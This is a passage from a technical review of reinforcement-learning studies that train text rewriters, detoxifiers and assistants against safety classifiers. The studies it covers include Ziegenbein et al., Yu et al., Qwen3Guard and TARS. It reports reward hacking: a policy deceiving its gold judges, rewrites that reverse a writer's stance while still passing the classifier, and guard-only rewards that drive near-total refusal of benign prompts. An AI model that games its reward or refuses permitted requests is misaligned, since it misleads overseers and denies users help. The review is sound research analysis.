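The trick worked on other judges too. On a public creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate the scorer. In this experiment the gold score itself became useless, and only reading the outputs revealed the failure.

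A proxy's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of replies did not show how a policy trained against it would behave. The 4-billion-parameter proxy that led to the deceptive policy scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning proxy scored 87.8. An engineer choosing between safety classifiers by their accuracy on existing comments has the same problem, because those comments do not include the texts a trained policy will write.

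### A gold model is not a person

Even without deception, a gold model can score a wrong answer above a right one. Gao and colleagues print several replies to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave 0.48 to the correct answer, "A sponge", and 0.55 to a reply that began "A pothole is a structural vulnerability". In their experiment, a policy's switch from the first reply to the second would have counted as an improvement.

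The design measures how badly the proxy imitates the gold model but not any difference between the gold model and what people want, so it may understate over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case some of the proxy's mistakes would not show up in the gold score.

The results are harder still to apply to a rewriter trained against a safety classifier. Heavy-tailed errors are a concern with preference scores because these have no upper limit, but the safe-class probability cannot exceed 1 and may be close to it before training begins. The proxies in these experiments were also trained on texts much like the policy's first outputs, whereas safety classifiers are often trained on comments written by people, so a rewriter's texts may be unlike the classifier's training data from the start. A classifier that is not given the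 source text also cannot detect whether a rewrite keeps its meaning, no matter how much data it is trained on. The gold score might therefore peak very early or fall from the start, and only human ratings of the rewrites can show whether it does.

An engineer could still adapt the design by using a large gold model that reads both the source and the rewrite, with a small safety classifier as the proxy. The gold model would need training examples that include sarcasm and changed meanings. Otherwise both scores could rise while the rewrites got worse.

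## Experiments with rewriters and detoxified generators

A few researchers have trained rewriters against real classifiers and then asked people to judge the results. Ziegenbein and colleagues did this in 2024 with four versions of the reward, so their experiment shows where a classifier and human readers agree and disagree.

### Four rewards for one rewriter

Ziegenbein and colleagues needed a base model that could already rewrite an argument when told to. They compared four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and chose the first LLaMA model (2023), which they had trained to follow general instructions. They then trained four policies from this model with PPO.

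One policy's reward was simply the score of an appropriateness classifier. The other three had a weighted average of that score and BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing a language model's representations of the words in two texts. The weight on appropriateness was 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4. (The printed formula attaches these weights to similarity instead, which would turn the classifier-only policy into a similarity-only one. The models' names and their results both fit the order used here.)

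The table compares the policies with the base model and with rewrites by five native English speakers. The classifier column shows the share of inappropriate arguments that a classifier labeled appropriate after rewriting. People scored the rewrites from 1 to 5 and ranked the six versions of each argument.

| Rewrites | Classifier | BERTScore | Appropriateness (people) | Similarity (people) | Fluency (people) | Mean rank |
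|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.621 | 0.620 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
| Classifier only | 0.960 | 0.253 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| Weight 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.359 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 |
| Weight 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.471 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| Weight 0.4 | 0.373 | 0.808 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |
| Human-written | 0.773 | 0.391 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |

Readers liked the classifier-only policy best. Its rewrites came first for 44.9% of the arguments, compared with 19.6% for the human-written ones.

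This preference partly reflects what the judges were asked. Ziegenbein and colleagues briefed them on appropriateness and then had them compare rewrites for overall quality and appropriateness, so faithfulness to the original was at most one part of their judgment. The classifier-only rewrites were also the most fluent, which would help them in any ranking. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (correlation 0.31).

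The policy with a weight of 0.4 learned mostly to leave the text unchanged. Returning an argument unchanged earns the full similarity score and therefore a reward of at least 0.6, which is close to what the base model got for its rewrites. As a result, this policy's outputs were less appropriate than those of the model it started from. Training had not failed, since under each of the four sets of weights, the policy trained with those weights gets a higher reward than the other three, if we treat the classifier column as the average score.

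### How far the penalty let each policy move

All four runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.001857, which Ziegenbein and colleagues had chosen in a search with equal weights. They do not report the other values they tried or a run without the penalty.

The next table gives the limit on the KL divergence from earlier (the gain in reward divided by β) for each policy. The limit holds if training did not lower the penalised objective. The calculation again uses the classifier column as the average score.

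| Weight on appropriateness | Reward, base model | Reward, trained policy | Largest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.620 | 0.634 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.649 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.960 | 183 |

The limits are rough, especially for the small gains, but they differ by a factor of about 25 at the same β. When the reward includes similarity, most rewrites that gain on one term lose on the other, so little reward is available to offset the penalty. Without the similarity term, the possible gain is much larger, and the same penalty allows a much larger change. Removing a term from the reward therefore weakens the penalty in practice, even if the coefficient stays the same.

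The classifier-only policy changed nearly everything. Its score on a measure of shared wording, where an exact copy scores 1, was 0.048, compared with 0.394 for the base model. Its text still stayed fluent through 3.2 million sampled rewrites, about 90 per training argument. The weak KL penalty may have helped, as may PPO's clipping or the use of small adapter weights (LoRA) instead of full fine-tuning.

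### Where the classifier and the readers disagreed

The policy trained with equal weights is the clearest case of a misleading proxy reward. The classifier scored it at 0.827, well above the base model (0.621) and also above the human writers (0.773). It also had the best combined automatic score of all the systems. But people rated its appropriateness at 3.15, slightly below the base model (3.22) and well below the human writers (3.60). In the ranking it came slightly ahead of the base model, so readers probably saw little difference between the two.

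The reward came from one of five classifiers that the group had trained on different parts of a single corpus. They evaluated each rewrite with whichever of the five had not been trained on the original argument. This guards against a classifier having memorised the argument, but much less against errors that all five share. The classifiers probably share many such errors, since their training texts overlapped and were annotated under the same scheme. For some arguments, the same classifier may have supplied both the reward and the evaluation.

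The base model's "before" score of 0.621 and the "after" score of 0.960 seem to come from different texts. The test set had 225 arguments, and no share of 225 rounds to 0.621 (139 successes give 0.618 and 140 give 0.622). The score does fit 77 successes out of 124, and the same row of figures appears in an earlier comparison of starting models on a different set of arguments. Chance could not explain the rise to 0.960 in samples of this size, but the smaller differences deserve some caution.

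Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, was also a poor guide to it. Perplexity is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so lower is meant to be better. The human-written rewrites had the highest perplexity of the six, 56, although readers gave them the second-highest fluency score. The classifier-only policy had the lowest, 21. Its prose was good as well as predictable, but a rewriter that made every comment blander would also lower its perplexity.

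BERTScore matched human judgments much better. Human similarity scores ranked the six systems in the same order as BERTScore, except that the human-written rewrites and the equal-weight policy swapped places. The average loss of meaning is therefore fairly easy to detect, though individual reversals of meaning are harder.

### Changed stances, and the missing writers

Ziegenbein and colleagues print several versions of an argument that President Bush should stand trial for war crimes. In the original, the writer calls him "some dumb Texan" and demands that he and Tony Blair be "executed or imprisoned". The policy with a weight of 0.4 corrected one small word but kept the insult and the demand. The equal-weight policy dropped the accusation and wrote only about the world's reaction to Germany's invasion of Poland. The classifier-only policy ended with a call for "international cooperation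 and solidarity" and invented the claim that British leaders had already faced justice.

A civil version that keeps the point is easy to write: "Other countries have faced condemnation for invading their neighbours, and Bush and Blair should stand trial too." None of the four policies produced anything like it. (The base model kept the demand for a trial, but also "dumb Texan".)

The judges could leave comments as well as scores. Most comments on the classifier-only policy were favourable, but some judges noticed that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the writer's stance. Sometimes the cause was a single changed word, as when "not" became "is". In other cases the policy added counterarguments and a conclusion that several points of view deserved consideration. Short arguments were affected most because they contained less material for the policy to use. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe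 these cases as rare, but the comments were voluntary, so they can't be used to estimate how often the stance changed.

Changing one word so that the meaning reverses probably lowers the objective very little. The KL penalty doesn't compare the rewrite with its source, and BERTScore averages over all the words, so one changed word in a hundred hardly lowers it. The reversal shouldn't lower an appropriateness classifier's score either.

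None of the judges had written the arguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues defend this by arguing that moderation should put readers first, because readers are the ones an inappropriate text may harm. But their stated aim is to prevent inappropriate language while people are writing. Such a tool has to offer its rewrite to the writer, who may well reject a polite paragraph that no longer accuses anybody. If a platform replaced the text without asking, the writer would appear to hold an opinion that the rewriter had generated. Ziegenbein and colleagues call changing a text without the writer's agreement ethically doubtful, and say their system is not ready for real use.

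### A rewriter with separate scorers for training and testing

Yu and colleagues presented their detoxification method, GEM, at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Unlike the argument experiment, it used different models to score rewrites in training and in testing. The reward was λ times the probability of being non-toxic, plus the similarity to the source, with λ = 5 in the final version. The non-toxicity score came from a BERT classifier trained on the ParaDetox training data. For testing, Yu and colleagues used a different similarity model and a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw, a separate collection of online comments.

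The table compares ordinary supervised training on all the ParaDetox pairs with supervised training on a filtered fifth of them followed by GRPO.

| Rewrites | Non-toxic (%) | Similarity | Grammatically acceptable (%) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
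| Qwen 2.5 7B, with GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |
| Human-written | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |

For Llama, 66 more of the 671 test sentences passed the toxicity classifier, with almost no loss of similarity, but 32 fewer were grammatically acceptable. Yu and colleagues suggest that clipping and the KL penalty kept the text fluent. Fluency fell, however, and they never trained without the penalty to test whether it would have fallen further. The fall might also have come from training on the filtered fifth rather than from reinforcement learning. The model trained on that fifth was the penalty's reference, and they do not report its fluency.

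Some of the drop in grammar score may be harmless, because a rewriter that stays close to a carelessly written comment will also keep some of its mistakes. The human-written rewrites score 88.23 on the same measure.

The paper doesn't print β. Yu and colleagues kept most settings at the defaults of Hugging Face's TRL library without naming its version, so the strength of their penalty is unknown. They also print the KL estimate with its ratio upside down. The estimator k3 uses π0/π, but their formula uses u = π/π0. Taken literally, it would average

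E[u − 1 − log u] = χ²(π‖π0) − KL(π‖π0)

which is 0.190 in the earlier two-token example, where the KL divergence is 0.144. When this estimate sits in the loss, its gradient is (u − 1)·∇log π, and on fresh samples the average of that is half the gradient of χ². A program that followed the formula would therefore apply half of χ² at each token, the kind of penalty that held back the rare exploit far better than KL did. Since the training ran in a standard library, the inversion is probably just a misprint.

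### Turning up the weight on non-toxicity

Yu and colleagues also trained the Llama rewriter with other values of λ.

| λ | Non-toxicity's share of the weight | Non-toxic (%) | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92.85 | 84.54 | 67.23 |
| 3 | 75% | 94.34 | 83.99 | 67.52 |
| 5 | 83% | 95.98 | 82.39 | 69.61 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 95.23 | 82.62 | 67.26 |

Raising λ from 5 to 7 made the output slightly more toxic according to the test classifier. Yu and colleagues propose that the reward classifier is more lenient and misses some subtle toxicity. Giving its verdict more weight cannot remove toxicity it has missed. This explanation could well be true, but the difference is only five sentences out of 671, from a single run at each setting. The change in λ was also small in effect. GRPO standardises the rewards, so only the relative weight of the two terms matters, and the classifier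 term's share rose from 83% to 87.5%. Comparing the two classifiers' verdicts on the same final rewrites would test the explanation better.

The joint score is more sensitive to the settings than Yu and colleagues suggest when they call it robust. A much older and smaller model from the ParaDetox team scores 67.83. The GRPO-trained Llama scores higher than that at λ = 5, but not at 1, 3 or 7. It also scores below the older model when the similarity threshold for filtering the pairs moves from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. All these scores come from the 671 test sentences, so if Yu and colleagues picked their final settings by comparing them, the headline figure of 69.61 somewhat overstates the model's performance.

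The results on unfamiliar data are better evidence that reinforcement learning helps. On comments from the DetoxLLM dataset, which none of the training had used, GRPO raised the share of non-toxic rewrites from 64% to 71% for Llama and from 64% to 74% for Qwen. Similarity rose as well. A policy that had only learned the quirks of its reward classifier would be unlikely to improve on new comments scored by a different classifier.

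Even so, more than a quarter of the rewrites on this dataset were still toxic, compared with 4% to 6% on ParaDetox. Yu and colleagues blame web addresses, usernames and emojis, which are common in the DetoxLLM comments. They also report that the rewriter does poorly on implicit toxicity, such as the sarcastic remark about the mayor, because the training data contain few examples of it.

### A classifier-only reward that did not reduce similarity

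*Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy, 2024) describes ToxiCleanse, a rewriter entered in a competition for detoxifying text. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, then trained it further with PPO. They mention a similarity reward in the introduction, but the reward in their method is only the raw non-toxic score from an XLM-RoBERTa classifier, such as +3.5 or −2.8, minus a KL penalty whose coefficient they don't state. In the conclusion, they leave a similarity reward to future work.

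| Language and training | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, supervised | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.518 |
| English, with PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.541 |
| Russian, supervised | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.470 |
| Russian, with PPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.499 |

Ziegenbein and colleagues' classifier-only policy lost more than half its similarity, while ToxiCleanse's lost none. One likely reason is that ToxiCleanse's KL penalty held its policy near a model trained on faithful pairs, whereas the LLaMA model had only an instruction to follow. But the PPO stage also changed very little. Non-toxicity, the only quality in the reward, rose by about one point in English and not at all in Russian. A policy that changes so little will preserve meaning however strong the penalty is. Without β or the final KL divergence, we cannot tell whether the penalty was strong or the training was short.

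The competition's organisers had people rate 100 rewrites per language. The system placed second in English, with a score of 0.89, and seventh in Russian, with 0.70. Its automatic joint scores for the two languages were nearly equal, at 0.504 and 0.508. Different people judged each language, so their standards may have differed, but anyone who saw only the automatic scores would have expected equally good results. The human ratings cover only the finished system, so they don't show whether people preferred its output to that of the supervised model.

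### Text generators with and without the penalty

None of these rewriter experiments reports a run without the KL penalty, but one earlier study of text generators does. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) to continue sentence openings without toxicity. The reward came from a BERT classifier and was positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. They started with β = 0.1 and adjusted it during training to reach a KL divergence of 18 nats, for continuations of up to 20 tokens.

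All five printed samples from the run without a KL penalty are repetitive or incoherent. Most of the samples from the run with the penalty are recognisable sentences, though not elegant ones. With the penalty, the model continued "I see a Black woman with" as "a large family. I know many of her members." Without it, the continuation was "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship", and it kept repeating to the end. Other continuations without the penalty broke down into "cour cour cour" and "prec prec prec".

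The repeated "cour cour cour" is convincing evidence that removing the penalty made the text less readable. The size of the effect is unknown, because Faal and colleagues give no toxicity or fluency scores for the run without the penalty. They also don't say whether stopping that run earlier would have kept the text readable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, early stopping worked as well as a penalty.

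The result also shows that a loose penalty can still be useful. By the −log q rule, 18 nats is enough to move all probability onto a set of texts that the base model writes once in 66 million attempts. The target therefore allowed gibberish in principle, particularly when further repetitions of a phrase add little to the KL divergence. Yet the policy stayed mostly fluent, perhaps because the base model could already write non-toxic continuations, so moving further from it would have gained little reward.

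On toxic openings, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic fell from 70% to 4%. Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity, and the reward classifier's training data also came from Google, so the API and the classifier may share some errors.

### What a low toxicity score can hide

A generator can avoid toxicity by avoiding certain subjects or dialects. Faal and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of this. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues) reports that detoxified models covered marginalised groups and their dialects less well. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues) reports that detoxification made models worse at representing the language those groups use. One cause is a classifier that has learned to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse.

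Faal and colleagues therefore trained their reward classifier to identify both toxicity and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. This raised its F1 score on toxicity, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.77 to 0.89. They did not train a second policy with a toxicity-only classifier, so the benefit for the generated text is unproven.

In their results, the chance of a toxic continuation for openings about religion fell from 45% to 2%, but perplexity rose from 71 to 95. For the gender and ethnic groups they tested, perplexity changed by less than 10%. The text about religion changed in some way that the toxicity score did not measure. Neither measure shows whether the model still discusses a faith as its members would or has started to avoid the subject.

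### The same service as reward and judge

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the Perspective API both to train a larger GPT-2 model and to test it. The method samples texts, sorts them by reward into five equal groups and gives each group its own label. The model then learns, without a policy gradient, to imitate the texts in every group, given the group's label. To generate text, it receives the label of the best group.

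The method's KL penalty is in the opposite direction from the usual one. At each position, the method calculates KL(π0‖π) exactly over the whole vocabulary and adds it to the loss. Lu and colleagues compared the method with PPO under the usual penalty and with DAPT, an older method that continues a model's pretraining on non-toxic text.

| Model | Chance of a toxic text among 25 | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
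|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

PPO and Quark both nearly eliminated toxicity, as measured by the API, and made the text slightly less varied. Quark did a little better, but it differs from PPO in both the training method and the direction of the KL penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison which direction is better.

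People also compared Quark's texts with those of each other model. They rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs, more toxic in 7%, and no different in the rest. Quark and DAPT tied, with each rated less toxic in 12% of pairs, although DAPT was ten times as likely to produce a toxic text by the automatic measure. Quark also tied with PPO. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that people rated Quark's texts as less toxic than those of every other method. This was true on a second set of prompts, which came from creative writing.

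Part of the disagreement comes from the automatic measure, which counts a prompt as a failure if even one of 25 texts is toxic. If the 25 texts are independent, a failure rate of 36.0% means that about 1.8% of single texts are toxic, and 3.5% means about 0.14%. A person who reads one text from each model will seldom see a difference. The measure suits a company that worries about rare failures among millions of texts, but it greatly overstates how toxic a typical text is.

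The judges must also have used a different standard from the API's. They saw a difference in 28% of the pairs with GPT-2, while the API would classify only about 3% of GPT-2's texts as toxic. The judges were asked which text was less rude or disrespectful, so they were probably reacting to mild rudeness that the API does not classify as toxic.

People's ratings matched the classifier's scores better when the target quality was common and obvious. In a second task, Quark trained a model to write positive continuations, using a sentiment classifier both to provide the reward and to evaluate the results. People found the model's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of pairs and less positive in 4%.

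### What a second classifier can catch

The five studies varied different things, and none gives both a score and a human judgement for training without the penalty.

| Study | What it varied | Judge of safety | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegenbein and colleagues | Weight of similarity in the reward | Classifiers from the same set as the reward | Yes, for every policy |
| Yu and colleagues | Supervised stage, λ | Separate classifier | No |
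| Najafi and colleagues | PPO or supervised training only | XLM-RoBERTa, possibly the reward classifier | Only for the final system |
| Faal and colleagues | Penalty or no penalty, in printed samples | Perspective API | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Training method | The reward itself | Yes, in pairs |

A second classifier can expose reward hacking only where its errors differ from those of the first. Yu and colleagues' test is the most informative of the automatic ones because its two classifiers were trained on different data. It would still miss errors caused by gaps that both datasets share, such as too few sarcastic examples.

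A second classifier also becomes less independent as training goes on if engineers use its scores to pick the best checkpoint, λ and β, because they are then optimising against it too, though more slowly. It is safer to choose settings with one classifier and keep another for a single test at the end.

A person or another model has to compare each rewrite with its source to find reversed stances. If 2% of rewrites reverse the writer's stance, a reader who checks 100 of them has a 13% chance of seeing no reversals. Checking 150 cuts that chance to about 5%. Since Ziegenbein and colleagues found the problem mostly in short arguments, a sample with extra short comments would probably reveal it sooner.

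## Safety training of assistants with a guard model as the reward

The safety classifier used to train assistants is usually a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether prompts or replies are safe. If the reward depends only on the classifier's output, refusing is the easiest way to earn it, because an assistant can refuse any request and a refusal contains almost nothing that the classifier could flag.

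### The Qwen3Guard experiment

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. They label a reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also label whether it refuses the request. The team used the 4-billion-parameter guard to train Qwen3-4B, an assistant that can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first.

They compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was

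r = 1 if the reasoning and the reply are both safe, and 0 otherwise

with "controversial" counting as not safe. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the reply is unsafe

r = min(−5, h) if the reply is a refusal

r = h otherwise

The training algorithm was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for the whole reply instead of one per token. Like GRPO, it standardises the rewards within each group of replies to the same prompt. The next table compares the two rewards on a group of four replies, using invented values of h.

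| Reply | h | Guard-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, very helpful | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Safe, fairly helpful | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | −1 | 1 | 0.58 | −5 | −0.41 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 0 | −1.73 | −10 | −1.44 |

The hybrid reward discourages the refusal here because the group contains better replies. If the group contained only refusals and unsafe replies, the reward would encourage the refusals, so refusing remains the fallback.

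The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, some disguised as innocent ones. Zhao and colleagues had the base model answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 prompts for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning. They tested the trained models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. To avoid giving credit for tricks that worked only on their own guard, they used two other safety judges, a much larger Qwen model (Qwen3-235B) and a guard model called WildGuard, which also counted refusals. The remaining columns are general tests of conversation (Arena-Hard), mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench) and science (GPQA). All figures are percentages.

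| Model | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, base | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, base | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
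| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward produced a model that was almost perfectly safe and had a 96.6% refusal rate on the safety test. Refusing a harmful request is often right, but only 90.5% of the test prompts were harmful. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts. It still solved mathematics problems as well as before, so the excessive refusals were probably limited to prompts that look harmful.

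This kind of over-refusal is usually called reward hacking, though the guard is correct to label a refusal safe. The reward leaves out usefulness, so even a perfect guard would have given the same behaviour the full reward. Real guards can make the problem worse, because *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models can treat signs of refusal as evidence of safety.

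The hybrid reward removed most of the refusals, but its safety result depends on which model judges it. Zhao and colleagues emphasise WildGuard's figures, which rise from about 60% to over 97%. The larger Qwen model still classified 13.5% of the hybrid model's direct answers as not safe. The two judges give similar results for the guard-only model, presumably because refusals are easier to classify than partial answers to harmful requests.

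In one printed example of such an answer, the prompt asks, supposedly for a thriller, how someone could make a relative's fall look like an accident. The base model supplied a method. The hybrid model gave none and wrote instead about motive, misdirection and the consequences for the character. That is a sensible reply for a novelist, but a model could also learn to answer everything in this general way, and the refusal rate would not show it. The Arena-Hard scores rose, which is mildly reassuring. The largest loss in the general tests was 4.7 points on GPQA with reasoning, which weakens the claim that the hybrid model kept its abilities.

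Zhao and colleagues also tried using a guard without training the assistant. A version of the guard checked each token as the assistant wrote it. Whenever the guard flagged the text as unsafe, the assistant rolled back and tried again, up to five times. For direct answers, this raised Qwen3-4B's safety from 47.5% to 85.7% by the stricter judge, nearly the same as hybrid training, and the judged quality of the replies also rose. With reasoning, safety reached only 72.0%, compared with 83.4% for hybrid training. Users also had to wait an average of 70 to 101 extra tokens.

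### Whether a KL penalty would have prevented the refusals

The Qwen3Guard report mentions no KL penalty. GSPO's objective, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it, has no KL term, but *Thinkquel* (2025) notes that engineers can add one. The penalty in this experiment may therefore have been zero.

A KL penalty probably would not have helped much because, as with a rewriter, an assistant that already refuses often could start refusing always with a KL divergence of only a few nats. This is an inference, and the reported numbers allow a partial test of it.

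Qwen3-4B did not refuse often. It refused 12.9% of the time when answering directly and 6.5% with reasoning. By the −log q rule, the move is still cheap. Going from 12.9% to 96.6% requires at least

0.966·log(0.966/0.129) + 0.034·log(0.034/0.871) = 1.8 nats

and going from 6.5% to 95.2% requires at least 2.4. These are minimum figures, because the averages hide differences between prompts. For a prompt that the base model refuses once in 10,000 attempts, always refusing costs 9.2 nats.

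A small KL penalty would do little to stop the model from moving towards refusal, but it doesn't explain why training moved that way at all. With a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty, the optimal policy makes every safe reply at least as likely as in the base model. By WildGuard's verdicts, at least 64.7 − 12.9 = 51.8% of the base model's direct answers were safe without being refusals. The optimal policy would therefore refuse at most 48.2% of the time, whatever the value of β. With the stricter judge's safety figure, the limit is 65.4%. The trained model refused 96.6% of the time, so if the reward guard's verdicts were similar, it did not reach the optimum of any KL-penalised version of this reward.

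A likely reason is that a real model cannot control a long answer perfectly. Each answer to a harmful request has some chance of including unsafe detail, while a short refusal has almost none. Refusals also begin with similar words whatever the prompt, so reinforcing one makes the others more likely, whereas good answers to different prompts have less in common.

Suppose the safest answering policy the model can learn is 98.1% safe, the rate measured for the hybrid model with WildGuard. Refusing would then add 0.019 to the reward. An answering policy that safe could be as close as 0.35 nats to the base model, while the refusing policy is at least 1.8 nats away. The extra penalty for refusing would outweigh this gain only if β were above roughly 0.019/1.5, or 0.013. So a strong penalty might have prevented the refusals, though a weak one probably wouldn't have. Nobody has tested this by training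 Qwen3-4B with several values of β.

A smaller experiment provides some indirect evidence. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. In early runs they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, the replies became very short, and the model refused harmless prompts as well. The main recipe had a KL coefficient of 0.001, well below the estimated threshold. (The early runs may have used a different one.)

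### Rewards that distinguish good refusals from bad ones

The hybrid reward penalises every refusal, including refusals of requests that deserve one. Other designs make the reward depend on the request.

An early example came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for instance, when someone mentions self-harm) or a normal answer. A language model then graded each reply on simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward was

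R = R_helpful + Σ w_i·φ_i

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and φ_i is mostly the grader's probability that a statement is true. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights w_i to synthetic replies whose correct order followed from the policy, such as a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults and a reply containing the forbidden content. A judgmental refusal, or any refusal of a harmless request, therefore loses reward.

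The method needed little human labelling, as the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on only 518 labelled replies. But it needed a capable grader. The largest model they tried judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

The measure of success was an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness, so a model that is perfectly safe but useful only 10% of the time would get 18 out of 100. The rule-based reward scored 97.1, and training on human safety comparisons scored 91.7. But a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so most of the rule-based reward's advantage over human feedback came from avoiding the excessive caution that the human data had taught.

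Kim and colleagues solved their refusal problem mainly by changing the prompts. Their final method, TARS, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones and ambiguous ones that only sound harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 1 minus that score. Making an already safe reply look safer therefore doesn't increase the reward. For the other prompts, the reward is a preference model's score passed through a sigmoid, so refusing a harmless request gets a low reward. A reply in the wrong format gets zero.

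The more harmful prompts the mixture contained, the safer the model became, and the more it refused. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Using the preference model on the harmful prompts as well gave a similar trade-off, but over a narrower range. In a test with an automated attacker that keeps rephrasing a harmful request, the model trained on an even mixture withstood 94% of attacks when its reasoning was in the proper format, compared with 73% for a model trained to imitate another model's safe reasoning. The safety judge was a separate classifier, so the Moderation API's errors cannot explain this result.

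Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, also vary the reward by type of prompt. Their assistant can look up safety rules in a document while it reasons. On a harmful prompt, a reply that Qwen3Guard labels safe earns 1.5. On a prompt that is sensitive but benign, a safe reply earns 0.5 and compliance earns another 1.0. A safe refusal of a benign request therefore gets a third of the full reward. Faulty lookups cost 0.4 each, and a reply that invents a rule gets zero. (Zero is not always the worst outcome, however: an unsafe reply with a faulty lookup gets −0.4, another case of a multiplied reward going wrong below zero.)

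In training, the model tended to look up rules even when it didn't need them. The researchers countered this by giving more weight to the rarer behaviour in each group of replies. If seven of eight replies use the lookup and one doesn't, the simplest version of their formula multiplies the advantages of the seven by 0.57 and that of the eighth by 4, before any limits on the weights.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The over-refusal columns show how often the model refused benign prompts on OR-Bench-Hard and, on average, on the other four tests.

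| Model | Safe (%) | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard (%) | Over-refusal, other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.7 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| After supervised training | 96.0 | 47.2 | 8.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Reinforcement learning reversed most of the over-refusal that supervised training had caused. Averaged over all five tests, the final model refuses benign prompts about as often as the original. But one of the tests comes from OR-Bench, the collection that also supplied the sensitive training prompts. On the other four, the final model still refuses more than twice as often as the original. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, with smaller increases. Qwen3Guard both supplied the reward and judged all the tests, so its errors could have raised both the reward and the reported safety.

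These designs depend on correct prompt labels. If a harmful request is mislabeled as benign, the reward trains the model to comply with it. In the design of Wang, Wang and colleagues, an unsafe but compliant answer to such a prompt receives a reward of 1.0, twice that of a safe refusal.

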